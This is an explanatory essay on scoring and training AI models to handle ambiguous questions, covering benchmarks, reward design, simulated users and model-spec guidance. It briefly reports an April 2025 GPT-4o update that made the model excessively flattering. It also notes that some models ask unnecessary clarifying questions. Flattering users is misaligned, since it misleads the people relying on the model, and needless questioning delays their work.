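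How much time clarifying questions take overall is less clear. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who answered two clarifying questions spent about 26 seconds less reviewing each reply and 21 seconds less deciding what to do with it. But the researchers started timing only when the reply arrived, so these figures leave out the time spent reading and answering the questions. Participants rated the extra effort of the questions low, at 2.8 out of 7 on average. They could have used some of the time they saved afterwards to find the mistake.

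## How should answers to ambiguous questions be scored?

It is hard to say whether a broad answer, a committed answer or a clarifying question is best, partly because the ranking depends on the scoring rule. For example, the question "How many universities are located in Cambridge?" has two correct answers if we count two universities in the English city (the University of Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin) and three in the Massachusetts one (Harvard, MIT and Lesley). An answerer with the English city in mind might give the committed answer "Two". A broad answer would be "Two in England and three in Massachusetts", and a clarifying question would be "Which Cambridge?"

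The table scores each reply out of 1. The last two rows use invented penalties. The right number is worth 1 to the asker, reading about the other city subtracts 0.05, and having to answer a question first subtracts 0.2.

| Scoring rule | "Two" | "Two in England and three in Massachusetts" | "Which Cambridge?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply must equal the reference answer, "two" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply must contain the reference answer, "two" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
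| Reply must contain the reference answer, "three" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of valid answers given (recall) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| F1, which combines recall and precision | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Reply must avoid giving a single definite answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness to an asker who meant England | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Usefulness to an asker who meant Massachusetts | 0 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The reply "Which Cambridge?" scores zero under any rule that requires an answer, but it ties for first place under the rule against single definite answers. "Two" is the best reply for an asker who means Cambridge, England, but it is useless to one who means the other Cambridge. Averaged over all askers, "Two" scores higher than the reply about both cities only if more than 95% of them mean England.

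The reply about both cities ranks above the clarifying question here because a second number adds only a few words. If the answers were longer, the clarifying question could rank higher.

### From one right answer to several

Designers of question-answering tests traditionally assumed that each question had one right answer. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) challenged this assumption using NQ-Open, a test built from real Google searches. Pairs of annotators agreed on only 49.2% of answers in the NQ-Open test data, largely because some questions were ambiguous. Some mismatches were probably the same answer worded differently, since answers counted as agreeing only if their text matched.

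Annotators then searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of these questions. More than half of the questions set aside for testing models had more than one answer. Often the ambiguity became clear only during the search. For example, "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone movie come out?" has two plausible answers because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

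Suppose a reply gives m answers, c of them are correct, and the reference list holds n. The scores are:

precision = c / m

recall = c / n

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reply "Two" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. These scores depend on the list being complete. There is also a Cambridge in Ontario, and a reply that correctly added it to the other two would drop to a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.8, the same scores it would get for adding a made-up answer. Complete lists are hard to write. When Min and colleagues scored annotators' separate lists against each other, the F1 was only 0.61. Other annotators then checked and merged the lists, and on a sample of 50 questions these checks had an F1 of 0.89 against the researchers' own.

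The reply "Two or three" would get a perfect F1 score even though the asker couldn't tell which number belongs to which city. A stricter version of the score requires a rewritten question for each answer. It compares the words each rewrite adds or removes with those added or removed in a reference rewrite, so "three" earns credit only if its question adds something like "Massachusetts".

### Scoring a paragraph

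A correctly labelled list of answers can still confuse the asker. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" France had two rulers that year, and the asker needs to know that a revolution came between them. The researchers collected paragraph-long answers, averaging about 65 words, to 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA.

To score a paragraph, a separate language model tries to answer each specific version of the question using only that paragraph. The score, called Disambig-F1, measures how closely its short answers match the reference ones. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that this mainly measures recall. They therefore combine it with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording the paragraph shares with a human-written answer:

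DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

The table shows why the researchers wanted both. One system copied the top Wikipedia passage from a search, and another summarized that passage. The researchers also compared answers from people who had the list of readings with those from people who had only the question.

| Measure | Copied passage | Summary | People with only the question | People with the list of readings |
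|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 197 | 63 | 74 | 65 |
| Disambig-F1 | 25.8 | 21.2 | 39.0 | 77.4 |
| DR | 28.1 | 29.2 | 42.3 | 61.8 |
| Readings a human rater could answer from it | 36% | 26% | 53% | 94% |
| Overall impression in paired comparisons (out of 100) | 38 | 41 | 74 | 89 |

The copied passage answered more readings than the summary, but the raters slightly preferred the summary overall, and DR ranks the two the same way. The raters were the researchers themselves, though they didn't know who had written each answer. They compared answers to only 45 questions, so a three-point gap could easily be chance. ROUGE-L is also a crude penalty for padding, because it lowers the score of a good answer that uses different words from the reference answer.

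People who were given only the question covered about half of the listed readings, yet their answers made a much better impression than either system's. They were often compared with weak models from 2022, but the result suggests that a good answer can leave out many of the listed readings.

### Complete answers when each reading has several

*DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by using questions where each reading can have several answers. Half of its 3,600 questions contain a name that several things share. For example, "Which films were directed by one of the cast members of City of God?" could refer to the 2002 film or the 2011 film. A program looks up the answers for each film in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The ambiguous questions have about three readings and ten answers on average.

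The researchers tested ten models that could search Wikipedia. GPT-5 did best. Almost everything in its answers was correct, but they left out a lot.

| GPT-5's results | Questions with an ambiguous name | Questions without one |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 91% | 93% |
| Recall | 48% | 71% |
| Answers that were complete and fully correct | 13% | 21% |

The weakest model on the ambiguous questions had a recall of 8% and a precision of 74%. All ten models are now more than a year old, so current ones may do better. The two columns also cover different questions, but the ambiguous ones took slightly fewer steps to work out, so longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the lower recall.

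Requiring a complete answer is very strict. A model with an independent 90% chance of finding each of ten answers would find all ten only 35% of the time. Recall is more informative, but it doesn't show why an answer is missing. In 71% of GPT-5's failures, the documents it retrieved lacked some of the answers. Prompting it to work out the possible meanings before searching raised its recall on ambiguous questions by 13 percentage points. Much of the problem therefore seems to have been incomplete searching, not just GPT-5 choosing one reading and leaving out answers it had found.

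Recall can also fail to show which readings an answer covers, because Ji and colleagues calculate it from the valid answers to all readings combined. The question about *City of God* has two valid answers for the 2002 film and four for the 2011 one. A reply that gives all four answers for the later film has a recall of 67%, though it is useless to someone who meant the earlier one. Giving one answer for each film covers both readings but results in a recall of 33%.

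### When covering every reading counts as abstaining

Some tests reward models for withholding a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false assumption, and others leave out something essential, such as which country the asker means.

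A small Llama model judges whether each response is an abstention. Under its instructions, "I don't know" and clarifying questions both count. For an ambiguous question, so does a response that acknowledges the ambiguity and provides "answers for each of the ambiguous possibilities". A single answer without any caveat doesn't count. The model is instructed to ignore the response's accuracy and length.

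This rule makes sense for finding models that are too sure of themselves, since an answer about both cities doesn't mislead anyone about what "Cambridge" means. But on the Cambridge question, it would give the same perfect score to a model that always covers both cities, one that always asks which city, one that always says "I don't know", and one that points out the ambiguity and then gets both numbers wrong. It would also fail the answer "Two" even if nearly every asker meant the Cambridge in England.

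This limits what the benchmark can show about differences between models. Its main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Averaged over all the datasets, Qwen 2.5 32B abstained on 71%, while s1.1, a version of it with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, abstained on 43%. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66%, and a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 on 46%. Both reasoning models were more accurate than the originals on questions that did have an answer. The reasoning models evidently gave more unqualified answers, but the scores can't show whether they asked fewer questions, covered fewer readings or just dropped their caveats.

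The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of responses. The human labelers distinguished full from partial abstentions, but the judge can only output yes or no. It also receives a label stating whether the question calls for abstention, which could tip borderline decisions towards "yes" on the questions used to calculate recall.

Kirichenko and colleagues left out one set of questions whose answers depend on the date, because these usually have several answers and so don't call for abstention. The same could be said of the Cambridge question. Whether a model should give several answers to such a question or abstain therefore depends partly on how the test's designers classify it.

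### Giving credit for a clarifying question

A test can score a clarifying question by giving the model the user's reply and marking the answer that follows. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question, and sets models three tasks: detecting the ambiguity, asking about it, and answering once the user has replied. If a model asks "Which Cambridge?" and the user replies "Massachusetts", the model gets full marks for answering "Three" and none for answering "Two".

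Nguyen-Hien and colleagues told the grader what the asker had meant, which lets the grader judge an immediate answer and one that follows a clarifying question by the same standard. The score still has to include a penalty for the extra exchange, or asking would never score lower than guessing.

The quality of a clarifying question matters too. *LHAW* (2026) covers long tasks with missing details, in which an AI agent can question a simulated user. Another model checks the agent's questions for seven kinds of fault. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, the rate of asking for too little was 26%, and it was 48% in trials where the task failed. Poor questions may have caused some of these failures, but harder tasks could also have led to both the poor questions and the failures.

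### Rubrics and checklists

Graders often score long answers with a rubric, which may be a checklist of points that a good answer should contain. If the score is just the share of those points that an answer includes, adding material can raise the score but never lower it.

Suppose a checklist has ten points. A long answer includes nine of them and 21 irrelevant statements, while a focused answer includes seven and nothing irrelevant. The long answer has higher recall (0.9 against 0.7), but its precision is only 0.3, so its F1 score is lower (0.45 against 0.82). A grader that favours broad, vague answers, as some preference models do, could shift the scores further towards the long answer.

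Before penalising irrelevant material, scorers have to decide whether an answer is for one particular asker or for anyone who might ask the question. The number of universities in Massachusetts is irrelevant to someone who meant England, but it belongs on a checklist that covers both readings. An answer that gives both numbers gets full marks and no penalty on that checklist, but loses marks for half of what it says if the checklist covers only what one asker meant.

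Wen and colleagues used the narrower kind of checklist to test research agents on complete and vague queries. Scores fell for a large proportion of queries even when only one important detail was missing or obscured. Agents that scored higher on the complete queries generally lost more points on the vague ones, partly because they had more points to lose. A test with only complete queries may therefore exaggerate the differences between agents in ordinary use.

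Some rubrics combine all their criteria into one grade. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) grades answers to ASQA questions from 0 to 5. A 5 requires the answer to address the question fully, resolve the ambiguity and contain only accurate, relevant facts. A 4 allows a minor oversight or inaccuracy, so the grade doesn't show whether the answer left out a small point or got one wrong.

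A checklist can't distinguish breadth from depth unless it records which interpretation of the question each point addresses. Without that record, an answer that makes three points about whether chiropractors can prescribe medicines gets the same score as one that makes one point each about their title, training and prescribing powers.

### Telling the grader what the asker wanted

People who compare two answers to an unclear question have to guess what the asker wanted, and their guesses may differ. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when graders don't have to guess. They took 3,580 queries from five datasets used to evaluate models. Only about 2% were ambiguous in the narrow sense, like "What is a transformer?", but three models all judged that 1,881 of the queries, more than half, needed more context.

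For each query, models then wrote follow-up questions and possible answers to them. For "Is coffee good for you?", one such answer might add that the asker has high blood pressure. People who checked a sample thought about 76% of the follow-up questions were important.

The researchers compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the ordinary condition, neither the models nor the graders had the context. In the second, only the graders had it. In the third, the models also had it when they wrote their answers. The table shows the first model's lead in each pair, in percentage points.

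| Pair of models | Graders | Nobody had context | Only graders had context | Models and graders had context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Models | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | +21 | +9 | +31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Models | 0 | −10 | +51 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | −15 | −13 | +15 |
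| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Models | +16 | −6 | +28 |

Giving context only to the graders changed the winner for all three pairs when the graders were models, though one pair had been virtually tied. It changed no winners when the graders were people. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model graders mechanically check whether an answer meets each condition, which magnifies small differences.

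GPT-4o and Gemma overtook their rivals in human grading only when the models also had the context and could write different answers. Each human result is based on fewer than 100 questions, and GPT-4o initially trailed by about 33 wins to 40, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

Tests with ambiguous questions are most informative when only the graders have context. If the model knows the asker is moving to Boston, a question about Cambridge is no longer ambiguous, so the answer shows how well the model uses context but little about how it handles uncertainty. If only the grader knows, the answer "Two" fails and the reply about both cities succeeds. Repeating the test with different askers shows how often each reply works.

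Context also raised agreement among graders, by 3 to 11 percentage points for models and 3 to 9 points for people, though most of the increases for people weren't statistically significant. With context, graders were 5 to 7 points less likely to justify their choices by style and other surface features.

However, the results depend on invented askers. GPT-4o picked one answer to each follow-up question, and those answers may not reflect what people who send such queries mean. If 95% of the people who ask about Cambridge mean the one in England, a test in which half the invented askers mean the other city will undervalue "Two".

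### Should a test leave out ambiguous questions?

If a test accepts only one answer to an ambiguous question, it may mark a reasonable reply wrong. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a model to flag underspecified questions in several widely used tests, and it flagged between 16% and more than 50% of the questions in each. Models did significantly worse on the flagged questions. When they rewrote these questions to be fully specified and kept the same reference answers, scores consistently improved. They treat the improved scores as an upper bound, since a model in ordinary use can't count on someone to fill in what the asker left out.

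Disagreement among people could also identify such questions. The entropy that Srikanth and colleagues calculated for Reddit threads is one way to measure this disagreement. A test's designers could have several people answer each question and set aside the questions that people interpret differently.

Scorers should compare annotators' interpretations of a question as well as their answers. Annotators may disagree because the question is difficult, because one of them was careless, or because the question is open-ended and has many good answers. Agreement can also be misleading. British annotators might all answer "two" to a question about Cambridge without thinking of Cambridge, Massachusetts.

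The main objection to excluding ambiguous questions from a test is that people do ask them. They made up more than half of the search queries that Min and colleagues set aside for testing, so excluding them would discard most of the test and leave a set unlike ordinary searches. Min and colleagues treated ambiguity as a normal part of looking for information.

Even tests of ambiguity leave out some of the hardest cases. Questions in AmbigQA have up to 46 readings, but Stelmakh and colleagues removed 417 questions with more than six, because that many readings would be hard to fit into a coherent paragraph. Saparina and Lapata expect at most five readings and say a clarifying question may be more suitable when there are more. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) doesn't score the quality of responses to questions like "Who won?", because the only sensible clarifying question is a general request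 for more detail. It also leaves out clear but open-ended questions, which have no finite list of right answers.

There are good practical reasons for each of these choices, but together they favour broad answers. A model can easily cover two readings in a paragraph, but it would do better to ask for clarification when a question has 46.

It is better to keep ambiguous questions, label them and report their results separately. The test could also include each specific version of a question, as Xu and colleagues did with database requests, to show whether a poor answer comes from mishandling the ambiguity or from missing knowledge.

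### Recording breadth and depth together

Scoring an answer for both breadth and depth requires a list of the question's distinct readings, an estimate of how many askers mean each one, and a measure of how well the answer addresses each reading. If pᵢ is the share of askers who mean reading i, and dᵢ is the answer's depth on that reading from 0 to 1, then the average depth askers receive is Σ pᵢdᵢ.

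Suppose again that 60% of people who ask whether chiropractors are doctors are asking about chiropractors' training, 30% about prescribing and 10% about the title. The depths below are invented.

| Depth on training, prescribing, title | Readings covered | Average depth for askers | Askers who get a depth of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 33% | 0.54 | 60% |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0 | 67% | 0.57 | 90% |
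| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 100% | 0.40 | 0% |

The last answer scores best on coverage and worst on every other measure. If askers need a depth of at least 0.5 to do anything useful, it helps nobody. The other two answers have almost the same average depth, but the second helps far more people. Researchers should publish the depth for each reading, because any single number leaves out some of these differences.

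The list should not contain near-duplicates, because an answer would then earn credit several times for the same point. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) has a model group possible clarifications into the smallest set of distinct readings, so "What is Obama's birth date?" doesn't count as a new reading of "When was Obama born?" Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tell their model to merge two readings if the same answer would satisfy both. This rule works well for rival readings but could wrongly merge compatible readings that share only part of an answer.

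Researchers could measure depth by extending the method from ASQA, in which a reader model tries to answer one short question for each reading. The model could instead try several questions per reading, from basic to detailed, and the share it answers correctly would be the depth score. For a reading about prescribing, the questions might be whether chiropractors can prescribe at all, how the rules differ between places, and whom to see for painkillers. People would need to check some of the results, because the reader model makes mistakes. In ASQA, human raters could answer the questions for 94% of the readings from the best human-written paragraphs, while the automatic score for such paragraphs was 77.

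The record should also include the answer's length, any false statements, and whether the asker can tell which reading each part addresses. If the response is a clarifying question, the record should include the final answer and the effort needed to reach it. The test also needs clear questions, where one reading has almost all of the probability. Saparina and Lapata expect exactly one interpretation and one answer for these, so a model that brings up Massachusetts when asked about Cambridge, England, would lose marks.

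## Can models learn when to cover, commit or ask?

Developers can use a scoring rule as a reward, so a model learns to write the kind of answer the rule favours. Saparina and Lapata used such a reward to train a small model to list the readings of an ambiguous question with an answer to each, and to give a single answer when the question is clear.

### Rewarding lists of readings

The model first reasons about what the question might mean, then writes up to five reworded questions, each with its answer. In one example, a reader of a passage about Silesia, a region of central Europe, asks when Bohemia ruled there and then, "What other state ruled it?" The reply lists Greater Moravia before Bohemia, the early Polish state after it, and the Holy Roman Empire in the 14th century.

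To calculate the reward, a program matches the model's answers to the valid ones, using each answer at most once, and adds up how similar the matched answers are. The total is then divided by a number that depends on the kind of question:

reward for an ambiguous question (recall) = total similarity / number of valid answers

reward for a clear question (precision) = total similarity / number of answers the model gave

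For database requests, the similarity is 1 if two queries return the same result and 0 if they don't. For prose answers, it depends on how many words they share.

The table shows the rewards for three possible replies, assuming each answer matches either exactly or not at all. In the last column, Greater Moravia is the only valid answer.

| Reply | Reward if all three states are valid | Reward if only one is valid |
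|---|---|---|
| Greater Moravia | 0.33 | 1 |
| All three states | 1 | 0.33 |
| All three states and two wrong ones | 1 | 0.2 |

Wrong extra answers don't lower the reward on an ambiguous question, so only the clear questions teach the model to keep its list short.

The mix of training questions therefore strongly affects whether a model learns to give one answer or two. Suppose a model can't tell whether a question has one valid answer or two. Giving both scores 1 if the question is ambiguous and 0.5 if it is clear, while giving one scores the reverse. The model then scores higher on average by giving both if more than half of its training questions are ambiguous.

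Saparina and Lapata trained one version of their model on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, and another on AMBROSIA, the set of database requests. In the training data, 11% of the Abg-CoQA questions and 30% of the AMBROSIA ones were ambiguous, so the researchers repeated the ambiguous questions until they made up three-quarters of each set. Without this repetition, the share of ambiguous questions for which the model found every valid answer fell from 61% to 16% on Abg-CoQA and from 74% to 9% on AMBROSIA, but its answers to clear questions became more precise.

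### What the training achieved

The researchers compared their model, based on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, with models given only a prompt asking for the same kind of list. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They used a third set of database requests, AmbiQT, to test how well the results carried over to databases the models hadn't trained on.

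For each dataset, the table shows how often a system found every valid answer to an ambiguous question. The precision figures are for clear questions.

| System | Abg-CoQA: found all | Abg-CoQA: precision | AMBROSIA: found all | AMBROSIA: precision | AmbiQT: found all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompt only | 46% | 41% | 4% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompt only | 46% | 42% | 18% | 58% | 38% |
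| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned on examples | 20% | 71% | 59% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with the reward | 61% | 41% | 74% | 75% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, prompt only | not tested | not tested | 16% | 54% | not tested |

The reward clearly increased coverage on all three datasets. The small model's win over GPT-5.4 on AMBROSIA is less impressive because it was trained on that dataset and GPT-5.4 wasn't. Fine-tuning on examples also beat GPT-5.4 on AMBROSIA, but that advantage didn't carry over to AmbiQT. The reward-trained model did better on AmbiQT, although it beat a prompted model almost 60 times its size by only 11 points.

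On Abg-CoQA, the training didn't teach the model to give only one answer when a question was clear. Its precision on clear questions was 41%, the same as before training, and it seems to have given about two answers to a typical clear question. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving extra plausible readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one. That may be right, but an assistant that did this would be irritating for everyday questions, most of which may be clear.

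The researchers also checked whether people could understand the lists. Three people looked at 30 ambiguous questions from each of the two training datasets and judged whether each reading explained the answer beside it. They judged that it did 90% of the time for Abg-CoQA and 92% for AMBROSIA. The judges had to assess the match even when the answer was wrong, so these figures measure how well the readings fit the answers. They are little evidence of accuracy or of whether people want such a list.

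### When a list is the right reply

An explicit list shows the asker which answer belongs to which reading. Someone asking about universities in Cambridge, England, can ignore the number for Cambridge, Massachusetts, and someone who sees a strange answer can tell which reading it answers. Software can also process a list more easily than a paragraph. The only training data developers need is several valid answers to each question, which they can sometimes get from annotators who disagree.

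It also seems hard to get the same breadth by asking a model repeatedly. Saparina and Lapata sampled ten separate answers to each AMBROSIA request from the untrained model, using a prompt that didn't mention ambiguity. The ten answers to an ambiguous request never included every valid one, because the model kept giving the same reading. When a model writes a list, its earlier answers are part of the input for the next one, so it can produce something different.

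That doesn't guarantee variety, though. In one example, someone asks for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, but four of the five items on the model's list are different ways of writing the same query. The researchers suggest removing such duplicates by comparing the results the queries return, which wouldn't work for prose answers.

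A limit of five is enough for these datasets, where ambiguous questions have just over two valid answers on average. It is too low for about 7% of AmbigQA questions and for many of the Reddit questions, which have about nine readings. A clarifying question may therefore work better for these questions.

The method is also designed for rival readings, since its prompt specifies that different readings should lead to meaningfully different answers. "Why don't cashiers just have chairs?" has several compatible readings. Five separate answers might repeat the same facts about shop rules and customers, while one paragraph could cover all the readings in less space.

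### Why the list beat the clarifying question

Saparina and Lapata also built a system that asks before it answers. A small model worked out possible readings and wrote an open-ended clarifying question. A much larger model, Qwen3 235B, then simulated users by writing every reply they might give. The small model answered each reply, and the researchers scored all the final answers together.

Even when it used the reward-trained model at every step, this system found every valid answer to 55% of the ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions, compared with 61% for the list. On AMBROSIA, the figures were 63% and 74%. The researchers traced the failures to clarifying questions about the wrong thing, simulated users that left out a possible reply, and different replies that led to the same final answer.

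This test puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because a real asker has one reading in mind and doesn't need answers to the others. Recall better indicates how many askers would get what they wanted, and the gap in recall was smaller. The list scored 78% and the asking system 73% on Abg-CoQA, and they scored 82% and 76% on AMBROSIA. The researchers had trained the model to write lists but not to ask questions, and the simulated users caused some of the failures.

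The readings were useful in both systems. When the untrained model asked questions without first working out any readings, it found every valid answer to 8% of the ambiguous AMBROSIA requests. When it was given the trained model's readings but still did the asking and answering itself, the figure rose to 60%. Learning to identify readings may therefore help a model ask good questions as well as write lists.

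Saparina and Lapata suggest combining the two, by showing the readings as options and letting the asker type something else if none fits.

### Counting three kinds of mistake

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested models that could either answer or ask. Each simulated user had a fixed list of preferences that together picked out one reading of the request. In a request about senior employees, for instance, a preference might specify whether "senior" refers to age, rank or joining date.

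The simulated user states a preference if the model asks about it or gives an answer that conflicts with it. If the model asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgement. The conversation ends when the answer fits all the preferences, or after ten turns.

The researchers counted three faults in each conversation:

- a wrong assumption, which the user has to correct although the model never asked about it;
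- a repeated question, about something the model has already asked or the user has already settled;
- an irrelevant question, about something that makes no difference to this user.

Irrelevant questions from the model count for less at the start, when it has little information about the user. For a user's question with two readings and one preference, an irrelevant question from the model counts as a half before the user reveals the preference and as one afterwards.

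Without instructions on handling ambiguity, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mostly answered straight away, even though the prompt told them how to format a clarifying question. On AmbigQA, they averaged 0.81 and 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation, respectively, and rarely asked a repeated or irrelevant question.

### Telling GPT-5.4 to ask

The researchers then told GPT-5.4 to clarify every ambiguity before answering and to make no assumptions. They also wrote a more careful prompt by having GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, review 600 conversations and turn recurring mistakes into rules. In the final prompt, they told the model to ask only about real ambiguities, put all its questions in one message, and accept the user's replies without asking for confirmation.

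| GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA | No instructions | Told to clarify everything | Careful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions per conversation | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions per conversation, weighted | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Average length in turns | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Conversations with none of the three faults | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |
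| Correct final answers | 63.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |

The blunt instruction prevented about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of conversations. Much of the extra length came from repetition. For example, after a user had narrowed the meaning of "why", the model might keep splitting it into finer meanings and asking about those.

The careful prompt made more conversations fault-free, although GPT-5.4 still made most of the wrong assumptions it had made before. Dutta and colleagues call the result Pareto-optimal, meaning no other strategy they tested was better on one fault without being worse on another. GPT-5.4 without instructions is also Pareto-optimal, because it asked fewer repeated and irrelevant questions. Which is better depends on how much a wrong assumption bothers the user compared with an unnecessary question.

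Accuracy hardly changed with the careful prompt. GPT-5.4 still got more than a third of the answers wrong, so asking about the reading did little to make up for missing knowledge.

The blunt instruction worked better for chart requests, where it raised the share of fault-free conversations from 20% to 30% and added only about half a turn. A request about the columns of one table leaves fewer things to ask about. On AMBROSIA, the instruction lowered the share from 36% to 17%. A general instruction to ask more questions is therefore risky unless developers test it on the kind of request their users make.

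### What simulated users leave out

Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 simulated users, one for each listed reading, so every reading counts equally. A model that always committed to one valid reading per question would suit 1,142 of these users, or 31%. GPT-5.4's fault-free rate without instructions was almost the same, at 31.8%.

If 80% of real askers meant the most common reading, a model that committed to it would suit 80% of them. The careful prompt tells the model not to assume the best-known reading when a less common one is possible. This is good advice for a test that counts both equally, but it could lead to many needless clarifying questions when nearly everyone means the same thing. The test also contained only ambiguous questions, and the prompt told GPT-5.4 to expect them, so the results can't show how often it would ask for clarification when a question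 was already clear.

The simulated users also know what they want, notice every violated preference, and never give up. Real people overlook clarifying questions or answer them wrongly, and some haven't settled on a reading when they ask. Dutta and colleagues say their simulator isn't meant to copy real users faithfully and that its three counts may not capture how dissatisfied someone would feel.

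Fixed preferences make the test more consistent. The researchers compared their simulator with a more common kind, in which a language model receives the preferences and writes the user's replies freely. With GPT-5 playing the user, the common kind violated the preferences in 5.3% of conversations, for example by accepting an answer that didn't fit, while the new one did so in 1.0%. With the smaller Phi-4, the common kind made false or unrelated statements in 11% of conversations, while the new one made none.

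Neither this test nor Saparina and Lapata's can show whether listing is better than asking. Dutta and colleagues didn't evaluate replies that list several answers, but say they would treat each answer as a separate assumption. The reply "Two in England and three in Massachusetts" would therefore contain a wrong assumption whichever place the asker meant, while Saparina and Lapata would give it full marks.

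### What developers say they want

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Its guidance on ambiguity has long left room for judgement. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a guideline from the February 2025 edition to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Expressing uncertainty was a separate guideline, so the two roughly match the distinction between doubt about the question and doubt about the facts.

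In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. It said the model should identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". A mistaken assumption does more damage there than in an answer about chiropractors, where the user can ignore a bad paragraph, because deleted files may not be recoverable.

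OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models should understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new edition tells GPT to "cover all its bases if possible" when a question is ambiguous and to seek clarification as needed. He quotes a passage that warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model can raise points the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision.

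This guidance favours breadth more openly than the 2025 wording did, but under "if possible" the model still has to make the difficult choice of how many readings to cover. An answer that covers nine readings may be possible to write but still be poor.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the new Spec drops most of the style rules. Meanwhile, OpenAI has changed how long the models' answers are. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records an October update that made GPT-6's chat replies more concise for users without a paid plan, among others. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that this newer model also writes more concisely by default, and that OpenAI suggests developers reconsider prompts that tell it to be concise.

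Shorter answers should cover fewer readings, but models in the Reddit study still touched on most of the list in five sentences. A model could also save words by dropping the sentence that states its assumption, which would hurt the asker more than the shorter answer would help.

Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that it uses the constitution in training and that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

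OpenAI has also acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. *SpecEval* (2025) points to an earlier gap of this kind, when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering despite OpenAI's written guidance.

Dutta and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released before the new Spec, so their results can't show whether the new guidance has changed anything. They also don't clearly show that GPT-5.4 broke the earlier guidance, because a rule to ask "when appropriate" doesn't specify how often a model should ask. For anyone to test that rule, OpenAI would have to say which requests call for a question.

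### Rewards for whole conversations

Developers can also reward a model for how a conversation turns out, as Zhang, Knox and Choi did for clarifying questions. Saparina and Lapata describe two related projects. Chen and colleagues trained a model called ACT to ask about ambiguous questions and answer clear ones directly. Berant and colleagues used self-play, in which models practise with each other, to train an adjustable policy for asking clarifying questions.

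ACT's answers on Abg-CoQA averaged 75% similarity to the expected answers, compared with 83% for Saparina and Lapata's lists. But ACT was built on Zephyr, an older model, so the difference may have little to do with asking.

The simulated users affect what a model learns as much as the reward does. Under the penalties invented earlier for the Cambridge question, a model would learn to answer "Two" if 98% of the simulated users meant England, but to give both numbers if half meant Massachusetts. A training set that, like Dutta and colleagues' test, has one user for every reading, however rare, would make models too reluctant to commit.

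Saparina and Lapata suggest, as future work, training their own model to ask in this way, with simulated replies and the quality of the final answer built into the reward.

### Using what the model remembers

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may be able to choose a reading of an ambiguous question without asking. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection of the Model Spec on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

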